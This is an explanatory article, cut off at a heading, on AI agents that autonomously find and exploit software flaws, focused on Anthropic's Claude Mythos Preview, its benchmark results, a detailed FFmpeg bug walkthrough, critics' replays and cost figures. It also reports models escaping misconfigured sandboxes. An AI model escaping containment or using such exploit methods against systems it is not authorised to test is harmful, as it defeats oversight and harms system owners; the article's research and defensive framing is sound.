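# AI models that attack and repair software on their own, and what this means for cybersecurity

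## How coding skill becomes the ability to attack and defend software

Computer security is the work of keeping people from making a computer do what its owner did not allow. Most of that work is reading, testing and changing programs, and for decades a shortage of people who could do it well limited both attackers and defenders. Large language models, AI systems that developers train on text and program code, have eased that shortage. Models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series became good programmers between 2023 and 2026, and they gained the ability to attack and repair software along with that skill.

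*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to the paper, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. The skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Outsiders cannot inspect the training to check this claim, but it fits the results independent researchers have got from ordinary general-purpose models.

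### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. Suppose customers of an online shop can log in and view each invoice at a web address that ends in the invoice number. If the site checks that a visitor has logged in but not whose invoice it is, any customer can change the number and read another customer's invoice. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. Here, it could be a ten-line script that tries each number in turn and saves every invoice it finds. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, such as a line that compares the customer's account with the name on the invoice.

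The company that wrote the shop's software probably sells it to thousands of other shops. As long as the company does not know about the mistake, it is called a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to fix it. Once the company publishes a patch, the mistake becomes an N-day, and it stays dangerous on every site whose owner has not installed the patch. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), put the time between disclosure and exploitation at a matter of days and expected AI to shorten it further. Most intruders do not use zero-days. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from a research group at the Atlantic Council, cites an IBM figure that only 11 percent of data breaches in a year involved one.

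Many of the most serious flaws involve memory. Operating systems and browsers consist largely of code in C and C++, languages that let a program write past the end of the space reserved for a piece of data. The program usually crashes when this happens, but sometimes an attacker can choose what is written to the neighbouring memory and so control what the program does next. Getting from a crash to that control can be difficult, and security researchers distinguish between a proof of concept and a full exploit. A proof of concept is an input that triggers the flaw. It shows that the bug is real and reachable, as *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out, but not whether anyone could do harm with it. A full exploit gives the attacker control, which also requires getting past the target's protections, such as shuffling the layout of memory each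 time the program starts.

An agent is an AI model that runs tools and commands in a loop, using each result to choose the next step. An agent testing the shop's website might request an invoice, change the invoice number, find another customer's name in the reply, and write a script to check how many other invoices it can read. The model only produces text, so ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, passes its commands to a real machine, returns the output, keeps notes and ends the run when the budget runs out.

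If the shop's owner ordered all this, it is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Without the owner's permission it is a crime, though the commands may be identical. This capacity to serve both harmful and beneficial ends is called dual use, and in software even a single line of code can have it. A routine that finds and encrypts files can be part of a backup program or of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. DFRLab quotes researchers who found that a good phishing email, which tricks people into giving up a password, may differ from a marketing email only in its intention. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that agents themselves are also dual use, since an agent that can research, plan, write code, test hypotheses and run tools can do all of it for an attacker. Developers cannot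 remove the problem by deleting exploits from the training data. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) observe in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that many attacks come from reasoning about how a system works, and that a model that cannot do this is a poor programmer.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion into a company takes more than one exploit. ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' methods under 14 tactics. These tactics can be grouped into a few stages, each of which involves work that other people do as a regular job.

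An attacker begins by finding out which machines can be reached from the internet, which software versions they run, and who works at the company. Free scanning tools collect most of this, but understanding the results takes programming skill, because the attacker has to read unfamiliar web page source, configuration files and published code. An engineer who takes over an undocumented system from a colleague who has left spends the first weeks doing much the same thing.

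An attacker gets in by either stealing someone's password or exploiting a flaw. Finding a flaw means reading code for an assumption that does not always hold, like the shop's assumption that people only ask for their own invoices. Exploiting it is mostly debugging. The attacker runs the program under a tool that shows its internal state, sees where the attempt failed, adjusts the input and tries again. A developer with a bug report also reproduces the failure and traces its cause, but then writes a patch instead of an exploit.

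An intruder usually gets in through an account with few rights. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a machine than one was given, perhaps through a password left in a script or a flaw in the operating system. Much of it consists of reading error messages. An intruder who sees "Permission denied" on a file learns that the file exists and that another account controls it. A system administrator learns the same from that message when investigating a failed backup. Microsoft says attackers now use AI to interpret failed escalation attempts, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*.

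Lateral movement, going from one compromised machine to others on the same network, requires working out which computers trust which and writing small tools that run on systems someone else set up. Site reliability engineers at large internet companies do nearly the same work all day, moving between hundreds of servers, reading logs and fixing problems with scripts they have just written. The last step is theft or damage. To steal data, the intruder has to search through a large number of files, pick out the valuable ones, convert and compress them, and copy them elsewhere, as a database engineer does when moving a company's records to a new system. The intruder must also avoid notice throughout. Few legitimate jobs require this, though testers who check whether a company's alarms work do practise it.

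Attackers have used AI more at some of these stages than at others. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 percent had used the models to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 percent had used them for lateral movement. The lateral movement accounts had a mean score of 56.4 on Anthropic's risk scale of 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap may come from the scale itself, which counts how much the model contributed and how much harm could follow. The sample also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not catch and those who used only other companies' models. Still, the difference in use is plausible, because writing a tool without time pressure is easier to delegate to a model than acting inside a network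 where someone may be watching.

### Why the work suits agents

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) gives the clearest account of what makes some of this work easy to automate. Heelan built agents on two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and gave them a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An interpreter runs programs that other people have written. QuickJS does not normally let those programs start other software or open network connections, and Heelan's test relied on this restriction. Across six scenarios with different protections and goals, the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two.

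In Heelan's view, a task suits this approach when an agent can both search for a solution and check it without human help. To search, the agent needs an environment to work in, suitable tools, and a model good enough that each failed attempt improves the next. The check must be accurate and fast. Exploit writing meets these conditions unusually well, because an exploit does something that should be impossible, and a program can test whether that thing happened. In some of the runs, the goal was to start a command shell from inside the interpreter. Heelan's checking program counted the exploit as successful if it received a network connection that only such a shell could make.

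Other researchers have made such checks stricter. Cheng and colleagues describe ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd that divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities. Each capability is scored by a program rather than by a human or AI judge. For the easier capabilities, the program compares how the flawed and patched versions of the software behave. For the harder ones, it repeats the attack under several random memory layouts, so an agent cannot pass by submitting an address that works in only one of them.

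Automatic checking also helps agents search for flaws. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, from the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, explains that if an agent reports a vulnerability that does not exist, its proof of concept will do nothing when someone runs it, and the report can be discarded. If the agent overlooks a real flaw, the software is no worse off than before, as long as nobody takes a clean report as proof that the software has no flaws. For memory flaws, a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program touches memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues report that when Anthropic's team sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all of them were real. The shop's invoice flaw would not trigger such a tool, because the site works as normal and only someone who knows what an invoice is can see that the wrong person is reading it. Automatic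 checking therefore works better for memory flaws than for mistakes of logic, and a success rate for one kind should not be applied to the other.

Heelan allowed each run 30 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies bill by, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents solved most challenges in under an hour. The hardest challenge, with seven protections or restrictions in place, took GPT-5.2 a little over three hours. The successful agent cost about $50, and the total was closer to $150 including the agents that ran alongside it.

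Sums of this size change which attacks are worth making. An attempt is profitable on average when the gain from success, multiplied by the probability of success, exceeds the cost. If an attempt costs $30 and a success earns a hypothetical $3,000, an attacker breaks even when one attempt in a hundred works. Zhuo and colleagues base their argument on this calculation. Skilled labour used to be so expensive that attackers either picked a few rich targets or used the same crude tool on thousands. They note that the breach of the credit agency Equifax took months of effort. An agent that costs little to run and adapts to each victim makes small, badly maintained systems worth attacking too, even if the agent is not an expert.

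Running many copies of a model raises the chance that at least one finds a way into a program. If one run has a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one of 60 independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. It would be hard to hire 60 human experts with the same odds. Real runs are not fully independent, since copies of one model share its blind spots and can all fail at the same point. Anthropic's researchers reduce this overlap by giving each copy a different file of the program to read.

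Heelan cautions against generalizing too far from these results. QuickJS has at least ten times less code than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and the exploits used known gaps in the protections rather than a general way to break them. Mythos Preview's browser exploits have since removed much of the doubt about whether agents can handle larger programs. Live networks are a separate problem. An agent that writes an exploit on its own machine can fail a thousand times and lose only the cost of running it. Inside a victim's network, one clumsy command can alert the defenders and end the whole operation, so the agent cannot rely on trial and error. As a warning sign, Heelan suggests watching the job market for site reliability engineers, who run production networks, where one wrong command can also do irreversible damage, such as deleting the main database. If a company manages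 to sell agents that fully replace these engineers, the same models can probably navigate a victim's network. In January 2026 Heelan knew of no company that had completely automated the job.

### Degrees of autonomy

The human skill an attack still needs depends on who chooses the steps. When a model only advises, a person describes what is on the screen, the model suggests a command, and the person decides whether to type it. PentestGPT, an early assistant for penetration testers, worked this way. The person sets the pace and must be skilled enough to recognise bad advice.

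Some agents carry out steps that a person chooses, such as scanning a server or finding out why an exploit failed. The agent runs the commands, corrects its own errors and reports the result, and the person decides what comes next. One operator can run several such agents at once. Other agents are given only a target and a desired outcome. They work out the steps, abandon those that fail and stop when they have met the goal or run out of budget. DFRLab describes an autonomous hacking system as one that identifies the steps a task requires, then writes, runs and evaluates code until it achieves its objective.

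Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, borrows one finer scale from self-driving cars. Its levels run from 0 (no tools) to 5 (full autonomy), depending on which tasks the system does itself (planning, scanning, exploiting or repairing). Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, insists on the distinction that robotics makes between automation and autonomy. An automated system repeats what its designers specified, like a factory robot making the same weld all day, while an autonomous system adapts to situations they did not foresee. For example, a traditional vulnerability scanner flags whatever matches its list of known patterns, whereas an agent can pick a promising part of a website, write a test for it and interpret the result.

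Mayoral-Vilches also disputes XBOW's claim that its AI penetration tester is fully autonomous. The company made the claim after the tester reached the top of a leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of flaws in their software, but XBOW's own staff had reviewed the findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches considers a human to be in the loop whenever one can veto the result, and regards Level 5 as still an aspiration. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which sets out a five-step scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, likewise leaves the top step empty. This standard is sensible for a customer deciding how closely to supervise a product, but it is a poor measure of danger. XBOW's reviewers filtered out mistakes after the agent had done its hacking, and a criminal who doesn't mind a few mistakes can use such an agent without reviewers.

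Guru and colleagues found that, among accounts Anthropic had banned, neither an attacker's technical skill nor the number of techniques they used was a good indicator of risk. The attacker with the highest risk score used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. That operation stood out because its scaffold let the model link one stage of an attack to the next and act on what it found without waiting for instructions.

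### Automated hacking before 2025

People used machines to search for software flaws long before language models existed. Fuzzing, the most successful method, feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. A fuzzer for a video player takes a valid video file, changes some bytes, plays the result and repeats. Newer fuzzers such as AFL also record which parts of the program each input reaches, and they keep the inputs that reach new code to change further. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that attackers did, but that fuzzing has since become a routine part of defence. A project called OSS-Fuzz applies it to important open-source software. Whether language models will follow the same course is in dispute. Fuzzing is also limited because a fuzzer does not understand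 the program. It can miss a flaw that needs several unlikely conditions at once, and it cannot detect the invoice problem, because nothing crashes.

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest to build the best automated system for finding software vulnerabilities. The entrants, who had no language models, relied on fuzzing and mathematical analysis of programs. In 2023 DARPA started a similar contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that use language models to find and fix flaws.

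The models of that period were weak at the task, according to DFRLab's February 2024 survey of the research. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code, was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even simple scanning tools. In 2023, GPT-3.5 was hardly better at spotting flaws in Java code than a program that guessed according to how common each flaw was, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 performed poorly at building exploits. DFRLab also ran a small experiment in June 2023, in which four people, three with no coding experience, played hacking games with help from either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT supplied simple commands quickly, but it also gave false answers with no sign of doubt. One answer had 25 of its 30 characters right, including those at both ends, which made the error easy to miss. One participant lost more than an hour to a wrong value of this sort. Early agents did little better.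 In a comparison of 27 models, the best, GPT-4, completed 42 percent of its command-line tasks and 29 percent of its tasks on websites.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, an agent in a new DARPA challenge found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, without human help in the summer of 2024. The following spring, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found 15 zero-days in open-source projects with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Testers had to keep making their tests harder. The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges (puzzles in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string) and later to simulated attacks with many steps, according to its own account in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

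Official expectations changed more slowly. In May 2025 the NCSC still thought that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations before 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Eight months later, Heelan was using AI to produce working exploits for the price of a meal. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that some of its engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a finished one by morning.

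## Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits unknown flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, to repair important software. On the same day, Carlini and colleagues published results from about a month of testing the model on real programs, which they had turned to because the usual tests had become too easy. According to the system card, the technical report Anthropic publishes with a new model, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges it attempted from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, and succeeded in all ten attempts at each.

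Another weakness of tests built from old flaws is that the model may have read the answers during training. When the team asked for exploits of known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview cited published walkthroughs in a few cases. Nobody has published a walkthrough for a zero-day, and the software's makers can repair any zero-day the model finds.

### How the search works

The scaffold is simple. The team puts a program and its source code in a container, a sealed compartment on a computer with no connection to the internet or other systems, so an agent can crash the program repeatedly without harming anyone. Claude then ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet or checks who is logging in gets a 5. The agents start with the highest-ranked files, one agent to each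 file.

Each agent is Mythos Preview running in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a security flaw in a program. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, such as that the program copies a name from an incoming message without checking that the name fits. It then tests the program with a message containing a very long name. If nothing crashes, the agent can add code that prints intermediate values, or step through the program with a debugger, to find out whether the hypothesis was wrong or the message just failed to trigger the flaw. At the end, it either reports that it found no flaw or describes the one it found, with a proof of concept and the steps to reproduce it.

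The team gives each bug report to another Mythos Preview agent and asks whether the bug is real and interesting. This removes reports that are correct but trivial, such as a fault that would affect one user in a million. People choose the target, and at the end they check the most serious reports before anyone contacts the maintainers, the programmers who look after the software. Carlini and colleagues call a discovery autonomous when the model does the work between those two steps.

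### A number that FFmpeg used twice

One of the flaws is in FFmpeg, a library for encoding and decoding video that nearly every major video service relies on. In H.264, a common video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and each slice consists of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs the pixels of the block next to it, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table that records the slice number for every position in the frame.

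Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg fills the table with −1, which sets all 16 bits to one. Those bits represent 65,535 when read as an ordinary positive number, and FFmpeg uses this value to mark positions that no slice owns yet. The counter that numbers the slices, however, has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no upper limit on it. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never gets near 65,535.

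An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices. Numbering starts at 0, so the last slice is number 65,535, the same value as the "no owner" marker. When FFmpeg processes a block in this slice that has nothing to its left, it looks up the position on the left and finds the marker, which matches the slice's own number. It then treats the nonexistent block as a real neighbour, writes outside the memory reserved for the picture, and crashes.

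The use of −1 as a marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the surrounding code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic says automated testing tools had since run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Ordinary videos run the line, but it fails only at one particular number. A fuzzer that changes random bytes in a normal video is very unlikely to produce 65,536 valid slices in one frame, and one that favors inputs that reach new code would not favor five thousand slices over five, since both run the same lines. Human reviewers had a different difficulty, because filling a table with −1 and using a 32-bit counter are both normal in C. To notice the mistake, a reviewer has to consider both facts together and ask what happens at 65,535. An agent can do this by reading the code, without trying the 65,535 numbers before it.

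The flaw shows that Claude Mythos Preview can search code well, but it is weak evidence of danger. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. Carlini and colleagues do not rate it as critical and expect it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also turned up other flaws.

### From flaws to working attacks

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls and routers. The flaw allowed anyone to crash a machine remotely by sending it misleading confirmations of which data had arrived. Two mistakes in the code, the first normally harmless and the second normally out of reach, combined to cause the crash. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but the team could not have known beforehand which run would succeed, and it paid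 just under $20,000 for a thousand runs. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding.

A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was far more serious. It let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that shares files over the NFS protocol. The team used the same scaffold as for OpenBSD but also asked for exploits, so that it could report the most severe bugs first. After going through hundreds of files over several hours, the model produced a finished exploit. It had found that an incoming message could overrun the space reserved for it. The overrun was too small to hold the whole attack, so the model split the attack across several messages. An independent company later got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

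FreeBSD made the flaw easier to exploit. The system does not shuffle the memory layout of its kernel, the core program that controls the machine, and its usual protection against overruns did not cover this code. Carlini and colleagues admit that from reading the source they might have assumed the protection would work and dismissed the flaw as harmless. They learned otherwise because the exploit worked, which is a reason for defenders to write exploits too.

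Linux, which has stronger protections, was harder to exploit. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. It did manage to gain full control of a Linux machine when it started with an ordinary user's access, combining two, three or four flaws in nearly a dozen cases. For example, one flaw might reveal where the kernel keeps its data in memory and another might let the attacker write there, though neither would be of much use alone.

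The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart on shared hardware, but could not build a working exploit from it. Anthropic reports in the system card that outside testers gave an early version a properly configured and fully patched sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the software inside can do, and it found no new way out. The same testers saw it escape from sandboxes with known flaws or configuration errors. Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that only make an attack tedious, which a model can overcome by persisting, from those that put up a hard barrier, which they expect to keep their value. This distinction fits most of these results.

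### How far it is ahead of Opus 4.6

The clearest comparison with Anthropic's previous best model comes from a test on Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 of the browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had repaired them in version 148. Anthropic then turned the old flaws into a test. The model receives 50 groups of crashes and makes five attempts from each, 250 in all. An attempt fully succeeds if its exploit reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which JavaScript from a web page cannot do. Mythos Preview fully succeeded 181 times and got partial control in 29 more attempts, while Opus 4.6 fully succeeded twice.

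These exploits would not have taken over the computer of anyone using Firefox, because the test ran the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other protections that surround it in the real product. Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that when Anthropic removed those flaws and repeated the test, the rate of full success fell from 72.4 percent to 4.4 percent.

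The drop means that the first result mostly measures how reliably the model exploits two very useful flaws. But Opus 4.6 had the same two flaws available and almost always failed to exploit them. hugobowne's *Firefox 147* reports that in the harder version, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control in 85.2 percent of attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in 7.6 percent and almost never gained full control. Mythos Preview also settled on the same two flaws when it started from quite different crashes, and picking the weakest point is a large part of an attacker's job. Across both versions of the test, it used four different flaws to gain full control, while Opus 4.6 used one unreliably.

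In a second, broader test, Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one run for each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters a program. It grades the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 produced some 250 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs, or about one success per 700 runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* finds the number unimpressive beside Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe flaws. But the two figures come from different exercises, and fuzzers have already been testing these projects for years. Even at this success rate, the results would be useful to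 an attacker who could pay for 7,000 runs.

Two academic tests that appeared in May gave similar results. On ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues report, Mythos Preview gained full control of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, through 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did so with the standard scaffold. For one of these flaws, Mythos Preview carried out a plan of attack that Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, had discussed with another expert and that both had dismissed as too complex. ExploitGym, which researchers at Berkeley and other universities built from 898 repaired flaws, allows two hours per flaw and in its basic form switches off some protections. On this test, Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

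Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump to general gains in code and reasoning. If they are right, other companies' general models should reach the same level, even if no one sets out to build a hacking tool. The security expert Bruce Schneier expected this in April. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) saw no reason to think the model unique and noted that OpenAI was also withholding a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the public. Anthropic reports in a later system card that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests and both academic ones. In November, Mythos 5.2 brought a further improvement in finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

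### What outsiders could check

In April, outsiders could check only a little of this. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, and Anthropic would not describe the rest while attackers could still use them. Anyone could study the repaired code in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD. For some of the other flaws, Carlini and colleagues published hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash or write a different document with the same hash. If Anthropic later publishes a report, readers can therefore calculate its hash and confirm that the company had that report in April. Until then the hashes are very little evidence, and the researchers themselves note that the files behind them could be empty.

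Carlini and colleagues based their statement that they had found thousands of severe flaws on a sample. Security contractors working for Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. If this held for the remaining reports, the team reasoned, they had over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Tom's Hardware's main complaint was that the sample was small. A sample of 198 can be large enough for such an estimate, but these reports were not typical of the whole because the team had sent its most serious findings for review first.

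Much better evidence has since come from a public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026). By November 2, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 percent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "confirmed" is a broad category, which includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix.

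The dashboard also gives both the model's and the firm's severity ratings for 1,868 findings. The two agree in 88 percent of cases, almost the same share as in April, but they agree much less often on the flaws Claude rated most severe. Of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical, the firms rated only 170, or 56 percent, as critical and moved most of the others down to high. Overall, the firms rated 189 of the findings critical and 1,222 high. Outsiders have therefore confirmed well over a thousand severe flaws, but far fewer critical ones than the estimate of more than a thousand.

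Anthropic has also published the details of many individual flaws. Besides the one in FreeBSD, they include two that let a user take over a Linux machine, and flaws in two cryptography libraries, wolfSSL and Botan, that defeat the certificates computers use to recognise genuine websites. Another is in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, credits Anthropic with reporting the flaw and says it only affects users who have turned on an optional feature. Firecracker fits the description of the unnamed monitor in the April study, but the match is based only on that description, because the dashboard has its own set of hashes. The April article still shows its original hashes without the documents behind them.

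Some of the best evidence comes from organisations that tried the model on their own code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that by late May, Mozilla and Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, had each found hundreds of flaws with it. In April, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, had argued in *Claude Mythos* that with such partners involved, a false claim was unlikely because it would quickly have backfired. But Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic* reports that the model found only one flaw, of low severity, in the widely used download tool curl, and that curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, called the excitement mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that the model found problems at a notably higher rate than earlier tools. Curl is an unusual case, however, because other AI tools had already checked it. One of them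 belonged to AISLE, a security company that became the best-informed critic of Anthropic's study.

### What other models find in the same code

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, accepts that the results are real but doubts that they needed a restricted model. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave small, cheap models the functions in which Mythos Preview had found its best-known flaws. Most of these models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them). All eight models he tried detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters (numbers learned in training) for each word fragment it produces and costs 11 cents per million fragments. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, traced the whole chain of mistakes, while another, Qwen3 32B, labelled the code robust. Fort calls this unevenness a jagged frontier and concludes that the system around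 the model matters more than the model.

Critics replied that Fort had done the hardest part in advance. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the experiment to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. Fort had stated this limit himself. A test suggested by a reader was more damaging. Fort gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. A model that reports flaws in nearly all code will also report the real one, so the perfect score on the flawed code is much weaker evidence of the models' ability than it seems.

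Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that uses GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest model, to read every file without running the program. One request summarises the file, another looks for flaws, and several further rounds try to rule out the flaws reported. In tests on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, the scanner found it in two of three attempts and never flagged the repaired version, so the extra rounds solved much of the false alarm problem. Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, some 35,000 files, in ten hours. With the help of coding assistants, he examined the 30 to 40 most promising of several hundred findings, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team began to investigate another that was about 26 years old. Fort puts the fees for all the scans and comparisons at under $100.

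That is a small fraction of what Anthropic spent, but the two sums pay for different things. An agent that runs the program provides a crash along with its report, whereas someone has to sort the cheap scanner's real flaws from its false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the researcher clearbluejar repeated the experiment on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models and had the same problem. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. It turned up when clearbluejar ran the scan again, but among many false alarms.

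With more engineering, AISLE's full product does better. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three flaws in one FreeBSD release cycle, and that AISLE led five to one in an April release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort is selling a rival service and picked the comparisons, but the credits are public. They support his view that a good system built on widely available models can compete at finding flaws, but they don't show that it can compete at exploiting them.

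Flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* raises another objection, that Mythos Preview had read MIT's repair of related code in training and simply retrieved it. The post infers this from the history of the faulty FreeBSD code, which it traces to an older program that also has a descendant at MIT. MIT repaired its version in 2007, and FreeBSD adopted the code a year later without the repair. This weakens the argument that a zero-day cannot be in the training data, because a closely related flaw can be. But nobody has shown that the model relied on the old repair. Noticing that a program lacks a fix that a related program received is also a legitimate way to find flaws, and FreeBSD's own developers had 17 years to do it. According to the same post, Carlini's answer is that the demonstration was meant to showcase the exploit, not the detection.

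Independent work also leaves Anthropic's claim strongest for exploits. Fort's small models reasoned sensibly about how to attack FreeBSD, but he did not ask them to build and run an attack, and none suggested splitting it across several messages, as Mythos Preview had done. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), from Arizona State University, describes using publicly available models to find flaws in Windows drivers, web applications and the core of Apple's operating systems. Opus 4.6 also helped the team find around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, more than 20 of which have received numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

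Bajaj and colleagues turned one of the Linux flaws into a working exploit, which won a $10,000 prize from Google. The agent worked out the cause of the crash in several hours without help. It then spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's protections, until a human expert saw that an unrelated part of the networking code could delay a crucial step. The agent finished most of the rest, with some further advice. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still need human expertise at critical points. They used Opus 4.6, the model that managed two Firefox exploits in 250 attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built its chains of Linux flaws on its own, and that the two Linux exploits they describe in detail took less than a day each.

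## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

Each exploit in Anthropic's April study gave control of one program or one machine. An intruder who wants a company's research files still has to get from that machine to the ones that store the files, usually without a map of the network. Researchers test the ability to do this on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks and defences.

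Recovering from mistakes matters in a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the agent finishes 0.95^32, or about 19 percent, of its attempts. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once with the same odds, it passes a step 99.75 percent of the time and finishes about 92 percent of its attempts. Planning matters too, because an agent can use up its whole budget on a server that gets it no closer to its goal. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, reports that models often do well on separate tasks such as writing code but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors.

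Single tasks had also become too easy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, keeps a set of self-contained hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert about 12 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by May 2026 Mythos Preview had solved all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, even on a tight budget.

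### The Last Ones

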